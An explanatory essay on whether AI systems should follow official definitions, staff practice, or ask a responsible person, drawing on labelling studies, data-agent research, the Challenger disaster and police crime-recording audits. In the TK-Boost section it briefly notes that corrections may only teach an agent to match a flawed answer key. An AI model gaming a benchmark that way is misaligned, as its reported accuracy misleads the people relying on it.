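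Retrieval often misses the definition of a term because the definition may be many pages away from the clause that answers the question. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, only 29% to 44% of the sets of retrieved passages included the definition. Software can instead look for defined terms in the retrieved passages and add their definitions automatically. This method works for contracts because lawyers write their definitions down, and in a test on 1,200 questions it raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.2%.

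## Learning from practice instead of documents

A company that has never written down how its staff use a term could let a model learn this from the requests they approved, the conversations they had and the queries they ran. These records include exceptions that no document mentions, but they also include mistakes and leave out whatever nobody logged.

### Describing a dog and judging it

A developer who wants a model to enforce a ban on large dogs might ask people which photos show a large dog, then have software label those dogs as violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people whether each dog breaks the rule.

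The researchers invented four codes, covering clothes at work or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals, and was tested on 2,000 images or comments. For each item, 20 online workers who didn't know the code said which of the features they saw. The researchers counted an answer as a violation if the worker saw at least one. Another 20 workers read the code and said whether the item broke it.

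In all four settings, asking people to describe features produced more violations than asking them directly whether a rule was broken. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. If 11 of 20 people call a dog large but only 8 of 20 say it breaks the rule, a majority vote would evict the dog under the first method but not the second.

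Part of the gap may arise because the rule bans meals with any of three features, so small differences in how often people report each feature add up. If a meal has three doubtful features and workers have an independent 20% chance of saying "yes" to each, 49% of workers will report at least one (1 − 0.8³). At 15% each, only 39% will. But the small differences still need explaining, since people reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they were judging a violation.

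Balagopalan and colleagues think people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. They didn't test this explanation, but they ruled out some others. The gap remained when they told the workers who described features what setting the items were for. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments. Models trained on labels based on described features were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels. This comparison treats the direct judgments as correct, but an employer who wants a dress code applied strictly might disagree.

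The workers were strangers reading invented rules, so they had no working meaning to share. Labels built from the parts of a definition still differed from the judgments people made under the same definition. The difference would probably be larger for a team with its own exceptions.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, and related tests of language models have had mixed results. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that some models' judgments of violations responded to a rule's wording and purpose much as people's did. In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), six models checked posts against the published rules of communities on the social network Mastodon, and some evaluators found the models too harsh. But models that read rules aren't always stricter than people. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) cites a test in which a system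 given the rules of nine Reddit communities caught only 43% of violations.

### What tutors do and what they say they do

Experts often can't explain their know-how, so a model might learn more from examples of their work than from their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring for young children. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and built a three-step guide to answering a child's mistake: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to work out how the experts think. It produced an eight-step guide.

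In the first study, GPT-4o used the different guides to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths studied one of the guides, or none, and each responded to five mistakes. The researchers measured how far the participants' scores for usefulness and caring fell below the experts'.

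| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over no guide | Novices' shortfall from experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o, with conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| The same, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The eight-step guide from the conversations beat the guide from the interviews by 0.25 points in the first study and 0.52 in the second, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used it scored about as well as the experts, though the estimate is too imprecise to show that they were equal.

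Most of the improvement was in tone. The replies were significantly more caring in both studies, but not significantly more useful. The second of the eight steps was to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies began with something like "Good try". The interview guide listed encouragement as only one of many options. The experts' replies therefore showed that encouragement was a priority and when it should come, neither of which was clear from the guide based on their interviews.

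The paper's title claims more than this. The interview guide was a summary by researchers, not something the experts had written to teach beginners. When GPT-4o also had to keep to three steps, its advantage over that guide was no longer significant, so the format may explain much of the result. In the first study, general teaching tips from two American colleges did about as well overall, although they led to less useful replies. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies much as GPT-4o did, but nobody measured whether children learned more.

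The examples were also cleaner than ordinary records. The experts had written their replies for researchers, in response to mistakes from other tutors' lessons. Each conversation included both the expert's reply and the novice's original one, so GPT-4o could compare them. A company's chat logs rarely contain a better answer next to the one a hurried employee sent.

### Past queries and short corrections

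Data agents also leave traces of their work. *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales table whose "brand" column is often empty. The "name" column reliably starts with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max". An agent asked for sales by brand uses the "brand" column and gets the wrong answer. If software saves that attempt and shows it to the agent with a later question, the agent may repeat the mistake.

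Their system, TK-Boost, saves a short correction instead, such as "use the name column to find brands". It works in four steps:

1. The agent answers practice questions for which someone has already written correct queries.
2. When an answer is wrong, a language model changes the query one clause at a time until the result is right, then discards the changes that weren't needed.
3. The model turns each useful change into a general correction and notes which tables, columns or commands it applies to.
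4. When a new question comes in, the agent drafts a query. TK-Boost finds the corrections that match each part of the draft and tells the agent what to fix.

Agarwal and colleagues tested it on the Spider 2.0 and BIRD benchmarks, using up to about a quarter of the questions for practice and the rest for testing. The largest gains were 16.9 points on Spider 2.0 and 13.7 on BIRD. The Spider 2.0 gain came from a set of 101 test questions, on which GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 44.6%. TK-Boost fixed 18.1% of the questions and broke 1.2%. (The paper calls the 18.1% a share of the agent's errors, but the figures only add up as shares of all questions.)

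Reusing past work raised accuracy on the same questions by only 2 to 4 points. It fixed more than 5% of them but broke about 3% that the agent had previously got right. So past queries did some harm but still helped on balance. A further test kept TK-Boost's method of finding and applying material and changed only what it stored:

| What the agent received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
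| Past questions with their correct queries | 32.7% |
| Advice a model wrote in a single attempt | 36.7% |
| Corrections specific to one query | 41.6% |
| General corrections | 44.6% |

The timing of corrections mattered about as much as their content. Accuracy was only 31.7% when software picked corrections by comparing the new question with old ones and supplied them before the agent wrote anything. It was 35.6% when the agent received all 80 corrections at once. A company that collects good corrections and pastes them into a prompt may therefore see less benefit than it expects.

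TK-Boost also depends on correct queries for the practice questions. At the software company whose account managers keep unpaid contracts "active" for 60 days, someone would already have to know about the 60 days and have written a query that accounts for them. If the practice queries filtered on "active" alone, TK-Boost would teach the agent to do the same. Spider 2.0's official answers also contain errors, so some corrections may only have taught the agent to match the answer key.

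### A refund limit of $50

Imagine a shop whose policy limits refunds to $50. Its clerks approve up to $80 for customers who have been with the shop for at least five years, and they teach new colleagues to do the same. Last year the shop received 1,000 requests:

| Request | Number | Policy | Clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 700 | Approve | Approved |
| Over $50 and up to $80, long-standing customer | 120 | Refuse | Approved |
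| Over $50 and up to $80, newer customer | 80 | Refuse | Refused |
| Over $80 | 100 | Refuse | Refused |

A model trained on the policy approves 700 requests. Its decisions match the clerks' 88% of the time, and it refuses all 120 long-standing customers who asked for more than $50.

A model trained on the clerks' decisions can learn the exception and match all 1,000 decisions if the clerks recorded the date each customer joined. If the data include only the amount, the model will match the most decisions by approving every request between $50 and $80, because clerks approved 120 of those 200. It then agrees with the clerks 92% of the time, more often than the policy model does. But it also pays 80 newer customers whose requests the clerks refused and the policy doesn't allow. At an average of $65 each, those payments cost the shop $5,200.

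A third model gets the policy, the decisions and the clerks' reason, which is that losing a regular customer costs the shop more than an extra $30. Even if the refund data lack the joining date, the reason makes clear that the date is needed, and the model can look it up in another system or ask a clerk.

The reasons behind a practice matter most when something changes. The clerks might stop at $80 because a manager reviews anything larger, or because they allow $30 of goodwill on top of the official $50 limit. If the shop lowers the limit to $40, clerks who are avoiding a review will still go up to $80, while clerks who add $30 will stop at $70. Last year's decisions look the same in both cases, so a model couldn't use them to predict what the clerks will do, however many decisions there are.

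Nobody seems to have tested these three approaches side by side. TK-Boost's corrections come closest to examples with an explanation, but they mostly contain instructions for the agent and only sometimes the reasons for them. Clerks may also make up a reason to justify a habit, and a model that relies on that reason will go wrong in new situations. The shop could check for this by asking clerks to decide some unusual cases and comparing their answers with the model's.

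The shop could have software ask the clerks for their reasons. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions employees about a dataset, tracks what is still missing and then questions the colleagues they recommend. It recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations. But language models played all the employees, so answering carried no risk. Real clerks who exceed their limit might just repeat the policy.

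Asking an ordinary chatbot to guess what clerks do is probably worse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well models predicted over 10,000 human decisions in bargaining and other multi-round games, before and after the training that makes their answers more acceptable to people. The version without this training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, though the trained version usually did better on single-round games. The researchers suggest that the training pulls predictions toward behaviour people endorse. If that holds at work, a chatbot would underestimate how far clerks bend a rule for someone they have dealt with for years.

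### What comes along with practice data

The shop's records could teach a model more than the $80 exception. If they include timestamps, they might show that clerks check whether a parcel is on its way back before they consider the amount. They might also show that clerks answer customers who threaten to leave first, a priority that nobody has put in writing. But the same records can teach a model things the shop wouldn't want it to learn:

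| Problem | What happened | What a model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Clerks approve requests under $10 without reading them | The reason for a small refund doesn't matter |
| Gaming | A clerk splits a $90 refund into two of $45 | Two refunds on one day are normal |
| Unequal treatment | Clerks bend the limit more often for people who write fluent English | Fluent customers are better customers |
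| Late entry | Clerks enter Saturday's refunds on Monday | Saturday's customers wait two days |
| Missing entry | Clerks refuse requests by phone and log nothing | Clerks hardly ever refuse |

Missing entries can do the most damage. If the clerks log only approvals, the data contain the 820 approved requests but none of the 180 refused ones. A model could then match every entry by approving every request, including those the clerks refused.

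Unequal treatment is hard to remove because the clerks' decisions are also the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues mention a real case, COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers trained it on rearrests, which depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Deleting the column for race or language may not help much if other columns, such as neighbourhood, contain similar information.

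### Could enough practice data replace the documents?

Content moderation offers some support for the argument that a document is only a poor summary of what people do, so a company with enough records could discard it. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which read text but return only a choice or a score. The models had to decide which rule, if any, a post broke, using either the full list of rules alone or the list plus five similar cases and their outcomes.

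| Share of correct answers | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Past cases clearly helped Jev, while Laya's results were inconsistent. With past cases alone, Jev did even better on the Reddit test set, at 58.3%. That score isn't directly comparable, because Jev only had to choose among the rules in the five cases and "no rules broken". But once Jev had similar cases, adding the written text of those few rules barely changed its score, which was 58.2%.

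The full list of rules still mattered for finding violations. On the Reddit test set, Jev identified the broken rule in 43.9% of violating comments when it had all the rules and the cases, but only 26.5% when it had just the cases, because it couldn't choose a rule that didn't appear in any of the five cases. In the six large communities, which had many cases, the two figures were nearly equal (62.3% and 63.9%). So for common situations, plenty of past decisions may be almost as good as the document. Mazzoni and Failla also warn that past decisions can reproduce old inconsistency and bias.

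Even a large dataset can lack examples of rare situations. If one refund request in 10,000 involves a recalled product, a log of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no such case (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). The written policy covers these requests in one sentence. There is also no practice data for a policy that hasn't taken effect yet.

Models can also stop learning while they keep receiving useful evidence. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated settings such as cafés, where the other characters followed an arbitrary hidden rule and a red X marked anyone who broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation 90.7% of the time when it was told the rule, but only 44.0% of the time when it had to work out the rule by watching and taking part for 200 steps. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 55.3%.

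The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly levelled off. They learned mainly from their own penalties and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol was using the rule that nobody could go near members of another group. It saw others break this rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after being penalized itself. A model that only reads a refund log gets no penalties to learn from. But a refund model could do much better, because the rules in this test were deliberately strange and training on thousands of records is different from watching for 200 steps.

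The shop also needs its written policy so that people can notice exceptions. A model trained only on approvals would treat the 120 refunds above $50 as normal. An auditor who compares the log with the policy can find them in minutes and ask the clerks about them.

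## Which meaning an AI system should follow

An AI assistant that finds refunds above a shop's official limit has to handle the next request straight away, whereas an auditor could take a few days to ask the clerks about them. The assistant can follow the official limit, follow the clerks' practice, or show the conflict to someone responsible for the rule. There is a reasonable argument for each option.

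### The argument for the document

1. The people who adopted the official definition were entitled to decide what the term means.
2. People outside the team rely on that definition and can't see the practice.
3. Practice can slide into danger without anyone noticing.
4. So an AI system should follow the document when the two conflict.

The support company's managers had the authority to decide that "resolved" means the customer confirmed the fix, and the agents had no authority to change that definition. Managers who know about a practice for years and let it continue have arguably accepted it, but an assistant would need some evidence that they knew. A manager who has seen only an 80% resolution rate hasn't agreed to count tickets as resolved when the customer never replies.

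An assistant has a strong reason to follow the official definition when people outside the team will rely on a figure. A client who renews a contract because of the 80% rate has no way to learn about the 72-hour rule. The reason is much weaker when only insiders will read the answer, such as when the head of the account managers asks about her own staff's "active" customers. So the assistant needs to determine who will use its answer.

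The best-known case of a practice gradually becoming dangerous is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which killed all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had begun finding rings eroded by hot gas. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains that the engineers ran tests when the problem first appeared and thought they understood it. The next launch went well, and the erosion didn't come back until a few launches later. A second ring held the gas in each time, so NASA waived the O-ring requirements instead of stopping to redesign the joint.

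Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and it doesn't require anyone to be reckless. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions convinced people it was safe to fly.

A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the programme would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38). NASA's tolerance of erosion would probably have passed the newcomer test too, because experienced colleagues would have told a worried new engineer that it was acceptable.

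But an AI system that followed NASA's current documents before the Challenger disaster would also have accepted the O-ring erosion, because the waivers were official. Astronomy magazine reports that NASA followed every prescribed procedure. The system would have noticed the drift only by comparing each waiver with the original requirement. The danger of drift is therefore a better reason to keep old versions of a rule visible than to obey the latest one.

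### The argument for practice

1. Nobody can do the work by following the text alone.
2. Practice contains knowledge that the document's authors lacked.
3. So an AI system should follow the practice when the two conflict.

In a work-to-rule protest, employees follow every written rule exactly and do nothing extra. Railway staff, for example, might carry out every check in full before each departure, so trains run late even though nobody has broken a rule. If the rules were enough to do the job well, the protest wouldn't work. Some of the delay comes from protesters choosing the slowest reading of each rule and often refusing overtime. But the rules allow the slow reading, so on normal days staff must be relying on something else to choose a better one.

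Still, a work-to-rule can show that staff need to depart from the written rules in some way without showing that they need any particular departure. The support desk has to do something with tickets from customers who don't reply, but it could close them as "no reply" instead of "resolved".

Working practice often contains knowledge that official documents lack, as when Xerox's technicians knew that error code E053 could point to a part the manual didn't list. But people see how a shortcut helps their own work more clearly than how it affects work elsewhere. The University of Groningen's *Digital workarounds* (2026) describes a study of 116 professionals and managers at two hospitals. In one example, a physician who is unsure of a diagnosis code enters a random one to get on with the consultation and never corrects it, so the hospital doesn't get the right payment for the treatment.

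The Groningen researchers would judge a workaround by whether it fits the organisation's intent and helps someone do the job. This is a better test than following either the official rules or usual practice. But an assistant can apply it only with information about that intent. Many policies don't state the intent, and managers and staff may describe it differently.

### The argument for asking someone

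1. Neither the document nor the practice can settle its own authority.
2. Someone in the organisation can settle it.
3. Asking costs less than choosing wrongly.
4. So an AI system should show the conflict to that person.

A policy can include a statement that it overrides local practice, but that doesn't prove the company still stands by the policy. Similarly, a log of 300 closed tickets shows that agents close them, but not that they are allowed to. Unlike a text or a log, a manager can change the policy or tell the agents to stop, and then answer for the decision. She can do this even though her authority could be doubted in the same way, since it also comes from a job description or from colleagues' habit of deferring to her.

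The assistant should ask someone who has authority over the definition and nothing to gain from the figure. A team leader whose bonus depends on the resolution rate, for example, has a reason to approve the 72-hour rule.

How much of a manager's time the assistant takes up depends on what it asks. Suppose it closes tickets itself and checks with the manager about every silent customer. At 300 tickets a month and two minutes each, she spends ten hours a month answering the same question, and she will probably start approving without reading. If the assistant instead asks once about the rule and saves the answer, she needs only one short conversation. It has to ask again only when it meets a case the answer didn't cover, such as a customer who is on holiday.

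Delay is harder to avoid. If the manager is away for a week, the assistant's safest choice in the meantime is usually the one that is easiest to undo, such as leaving a ticket open. But a hospital can't leave a patient with suspected sepsis untreated while a committee discusses a definition, so people have to settle that kind of conflict in advance.

An assistant can handle many conflicts without choosing between the meanings. When someone only wants a number, it can report in one sentence, without asking permission, that customers confirmed 500 fixes and that the desk closed another 300 tickets after hearing nothing.

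Workers may also have good reasons to keep their discretion unwritten. Suppose the scheduling clerks at the Canadian hospital quietly moved up patients whom the "Previously Cancelled" rule had missed. An AI assistant that asks the administrators to approve this could ruin a kind and useful practice. The administrators may feel obliged to forbid it, or they may write it into the policy, and patients may then learn what to say to get an earlier date.

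This drawback is real and justifies leaving some small acts of discretion alone. But the patients who wait longer as a result can't object to a practice they have never heard of. The case for keeping a practice quiet gets weaker as it harms people outside the team more.

### When the official definition had to prevail

In England and Wales, Home Office rules set out when the police must record a report as a crime. Officers can cancel the record if they have verifiable information that no crime took place, but not just because they are unsure. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014), the police inspectorate's report on all 43 forces, estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200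 of rape records.

Some of the missing records seem to reflect working meanings. Some police forces investigated first and recorded later, so a "crime" in their data was roughly a report that officers had already checked. Participants at a 2014 conference of chief officers discussed two cases in which police had taken children under ten home to their parents and recorded no crime. Some thought this was right, because a record would criminalise the children. HMIC replied that a record wouldn't criminalise them, since children under ten are below the age of criminal responsibility, and that without a record the victim can lose access to support.

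Many of the other failures were simply errors. HMIC mainly blamed weak leadership and poor knowledge of the rules. It found relatively little hard evidence of manipulation, although some forces accepted that pressure to perform had distorted their recording in the past.

Every premise of the argument for following the document holds here. The Home Office was entitled to set the rules. Victims and the public relied on them and couldn't see what police forces left out. Police recording had also drifted from the rules. HMIC compared police records with a national survey that asks victims which crimes they reported. In 2004, when outside auditors were checking the forces, police records contained over 90% of the comparable crimes. The audits ended in 2007, and by 2012/13 the share had fallen to about 70%.

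HMIC left officers free to use their judgement in dealing with offenders, including the children, and objected only that the crimes had not been recorded. An AI system could likewise use experienced officers' practice to suggest a response and the official definition to decide what to count as a crime. A model that learned what counts as a crime from the records of 2014 would have missed about 330 of every 1,000 violent crimes that people reported. Asking senior officers might not have helped, because HMIC found that even some of them were unsure of the rules.

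Recording has improved a lot since then. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, from the same inspectorate under its newer name, gives these estimates:

| Share of reported crimes that forces recorded | 2014 | 2016–20 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 80.5% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Violence | 66.9% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

(A 2023 change to the rules on harassment and stalking makes the latest figure for violence look better, but the inspectorate thinks the improvement is also largely real.)

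Police forces recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. HMICFRS estimates that 2.3% of recorded crimes shouldn't be in the data, which leaves about 5.19 million. If that is 94.8% of the true total, the total is about 5.47 million, and forces missed about 285,000 crimes. They did worst on incidents they had closed as "antisocial behaviour personal", where they recorded only 51.9% of the crimes. Half of the crimes they missed in these incidents were harassment.

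Strict enforcement has also led some police forces to record too many crimes. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that some adopted the approach "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us".

The figures had lost their National Statistics status, an official mark of quality, in January 2014, before HMIC finished its inspection. Pullinger (2015), in *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, mentions 16 requirements that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had to address to get it back. Recording has since become much better, but only the homicide figures have regained the status, now called "accredited official statistics", according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026). ONS's *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) says work on an action plan for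 the rest continues.

### A procedure for judging a divergence

Software can find departures from a prescribed process in a log, but it can't tell which ones matter. Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, propose five steps for deciding. The analyst stops as soon as one of them gives a verdict. ("Model" here means the description of the prescribed process.)

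| Step | Question | Verdict and action |
|---|---|---|
| Log error | Did bad data create the divergence? | If so, false alarm: filter it out |
| Model error | Is the model wrong, outdated or unsuitable? | If so, false alarm: filter it out and perhaps correct the model |
| Exception | Does the type of case, or something outside the organisation's control, justify it? | If so, exception: filter it out and perhaps add it to the model |
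| Effect | Across similar cases, does it help, harm or make no difference? | If no difference, neutral: ignore it |
| Response | Would a response achieve more than it costs? | If not, ignore it. If so, adopt a positive divergence and prevent a negative one |

The analyst judges the effect of the divergence by considering whether it breaks any rules, whether the process still reaches its goal, how cost, time and quality change, and whether the work becomes less predictable. She also considers risks and opportunities that haven't materialised yet.

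The support desk's 300 silent tickets might go through the procedure like this:

1. **Log error:** The timestamps are right and the agents did mark the tickets "resolved", so the data are fine.
2. **Model error:** The managers confirm that they still want "resolved" to mean the customer confirmed the fix, so the policy isn't out of date.
3. **Exception:** The desk can't make customers reply, but it could have given their tickets a different status. Their silence doesn't justify "resolved".
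4. **Effect:** The practice keeps the queue short, but it breaks the policy and raises the reported rate from 50% to 80%. The analyst judges the overall effect negative.
5. **Response:** A new status, "closed, no reply", would take a day to set up and would prevent most of the misleading entries. The desk should add it.

The analyst's verdict depends on how she describes the divergence. Closing silent tickets may well be a positive divergence that the company should adopt, but calling them "resolved" is a negative one that it should prevent. If she treats the two as one, she may ban a sensible practice or approve a misleading figure. Her verdict also depends heavily on the early steps. If she had accepted the customers' silence as an exception, she would have filtered out all 300 tickets without considering their effect.

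Grohs and colleagues built the procedure from 32 earlier papers, interviews with six practitioners and a discussion with three researchers. They then asked eight other practitioners, who had almost 15 years' experience on average, to apply it to invented examples of divergence. None reported a missing factor or category, and they mostly reached similar verdicts. On the first example, most judged the divergence in their own way and then fitted their judgement to the steps.

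The evaluation used no real company data and did not test whether the verdicts were right, which the researchers considered too subjective to measure. One practitioner said the procedure was exactly how they had worked for years, but nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions.

The Challenger case shows how much depends on the analyst's view of risk. The early O-ring erosion was neutral if judged only by its direct effect, because the shuttles on those flights all came back. Grohs and colleagues also do not settle how to weigh time saved against a broken rule, and they note that analysts usually discuss such trade-offs with management. The procedure is therefore most useful for preparing a clear question for the person who has to decide.

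### What exposure does to workers

A system that shows where practice conflicts with a document has to reveal what people do, and logs often include their names. Software that finds the 300 silent tickets can also rank the agents by how many each closed. A manager could then discipline the top-ranked agents for following a rule their colleagues taught them.

Agents who expect this may hide the practice without giving it up. For example, they could close silent tickets at irregular times so that a chart no longer has a spike at 72 hours, which would make the log harder to interpret even though it looks better.

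They may also stop talking. HMIC's online survey of police officers and staff produced many allegations about pressure on crime recording, but nobody came forward with firm evidence. The allegations may have been exaggerated, or people may have feared the consequences. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* describes James Patrick, a London police officer who said that the massaging of crime figures was common knowledge in every force and that the Metropolitan Police had forced him to resign after he raised concerns. Colleagues who heard his account had a reason to keep quiet, whether or not it was right.

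Li and Zhao warn that staff may report fewer failures when the reports carry names, and that an organisation could mistake the drop for success. For example, staff might report 20 exceptions a month to the people who maintain an AI system, then only two in the month after the company disciplines one of those staff. A dashboard would show 90% fewer problems, but the system would have a tenth as many cases to learn from.

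Exposing a workaround can also protect workers. Wolf and colleagues found that workarounds can become official practice if an organisation has a suitable way to review them. Once a 72-hour rule is in the policy, an agent can't get into trouble for following it. The Groningen researchers also found that harmful workarounds often led staff to agree on a better one.

Li and Zhao therefore want organisations to decide in advance who can read the raw accounts, whether the accounts need names, how staff can contest them, and whether to keep them apart from disciplinary files. The support company could tell its assistant, without naming any agent, that agents close silent tickets after 72 hours, and promise not to punish anyone for past entries. A police force couldn't reasonably make the same promise about wrongly cancelled rape reports, because someone has to answer to the victims.
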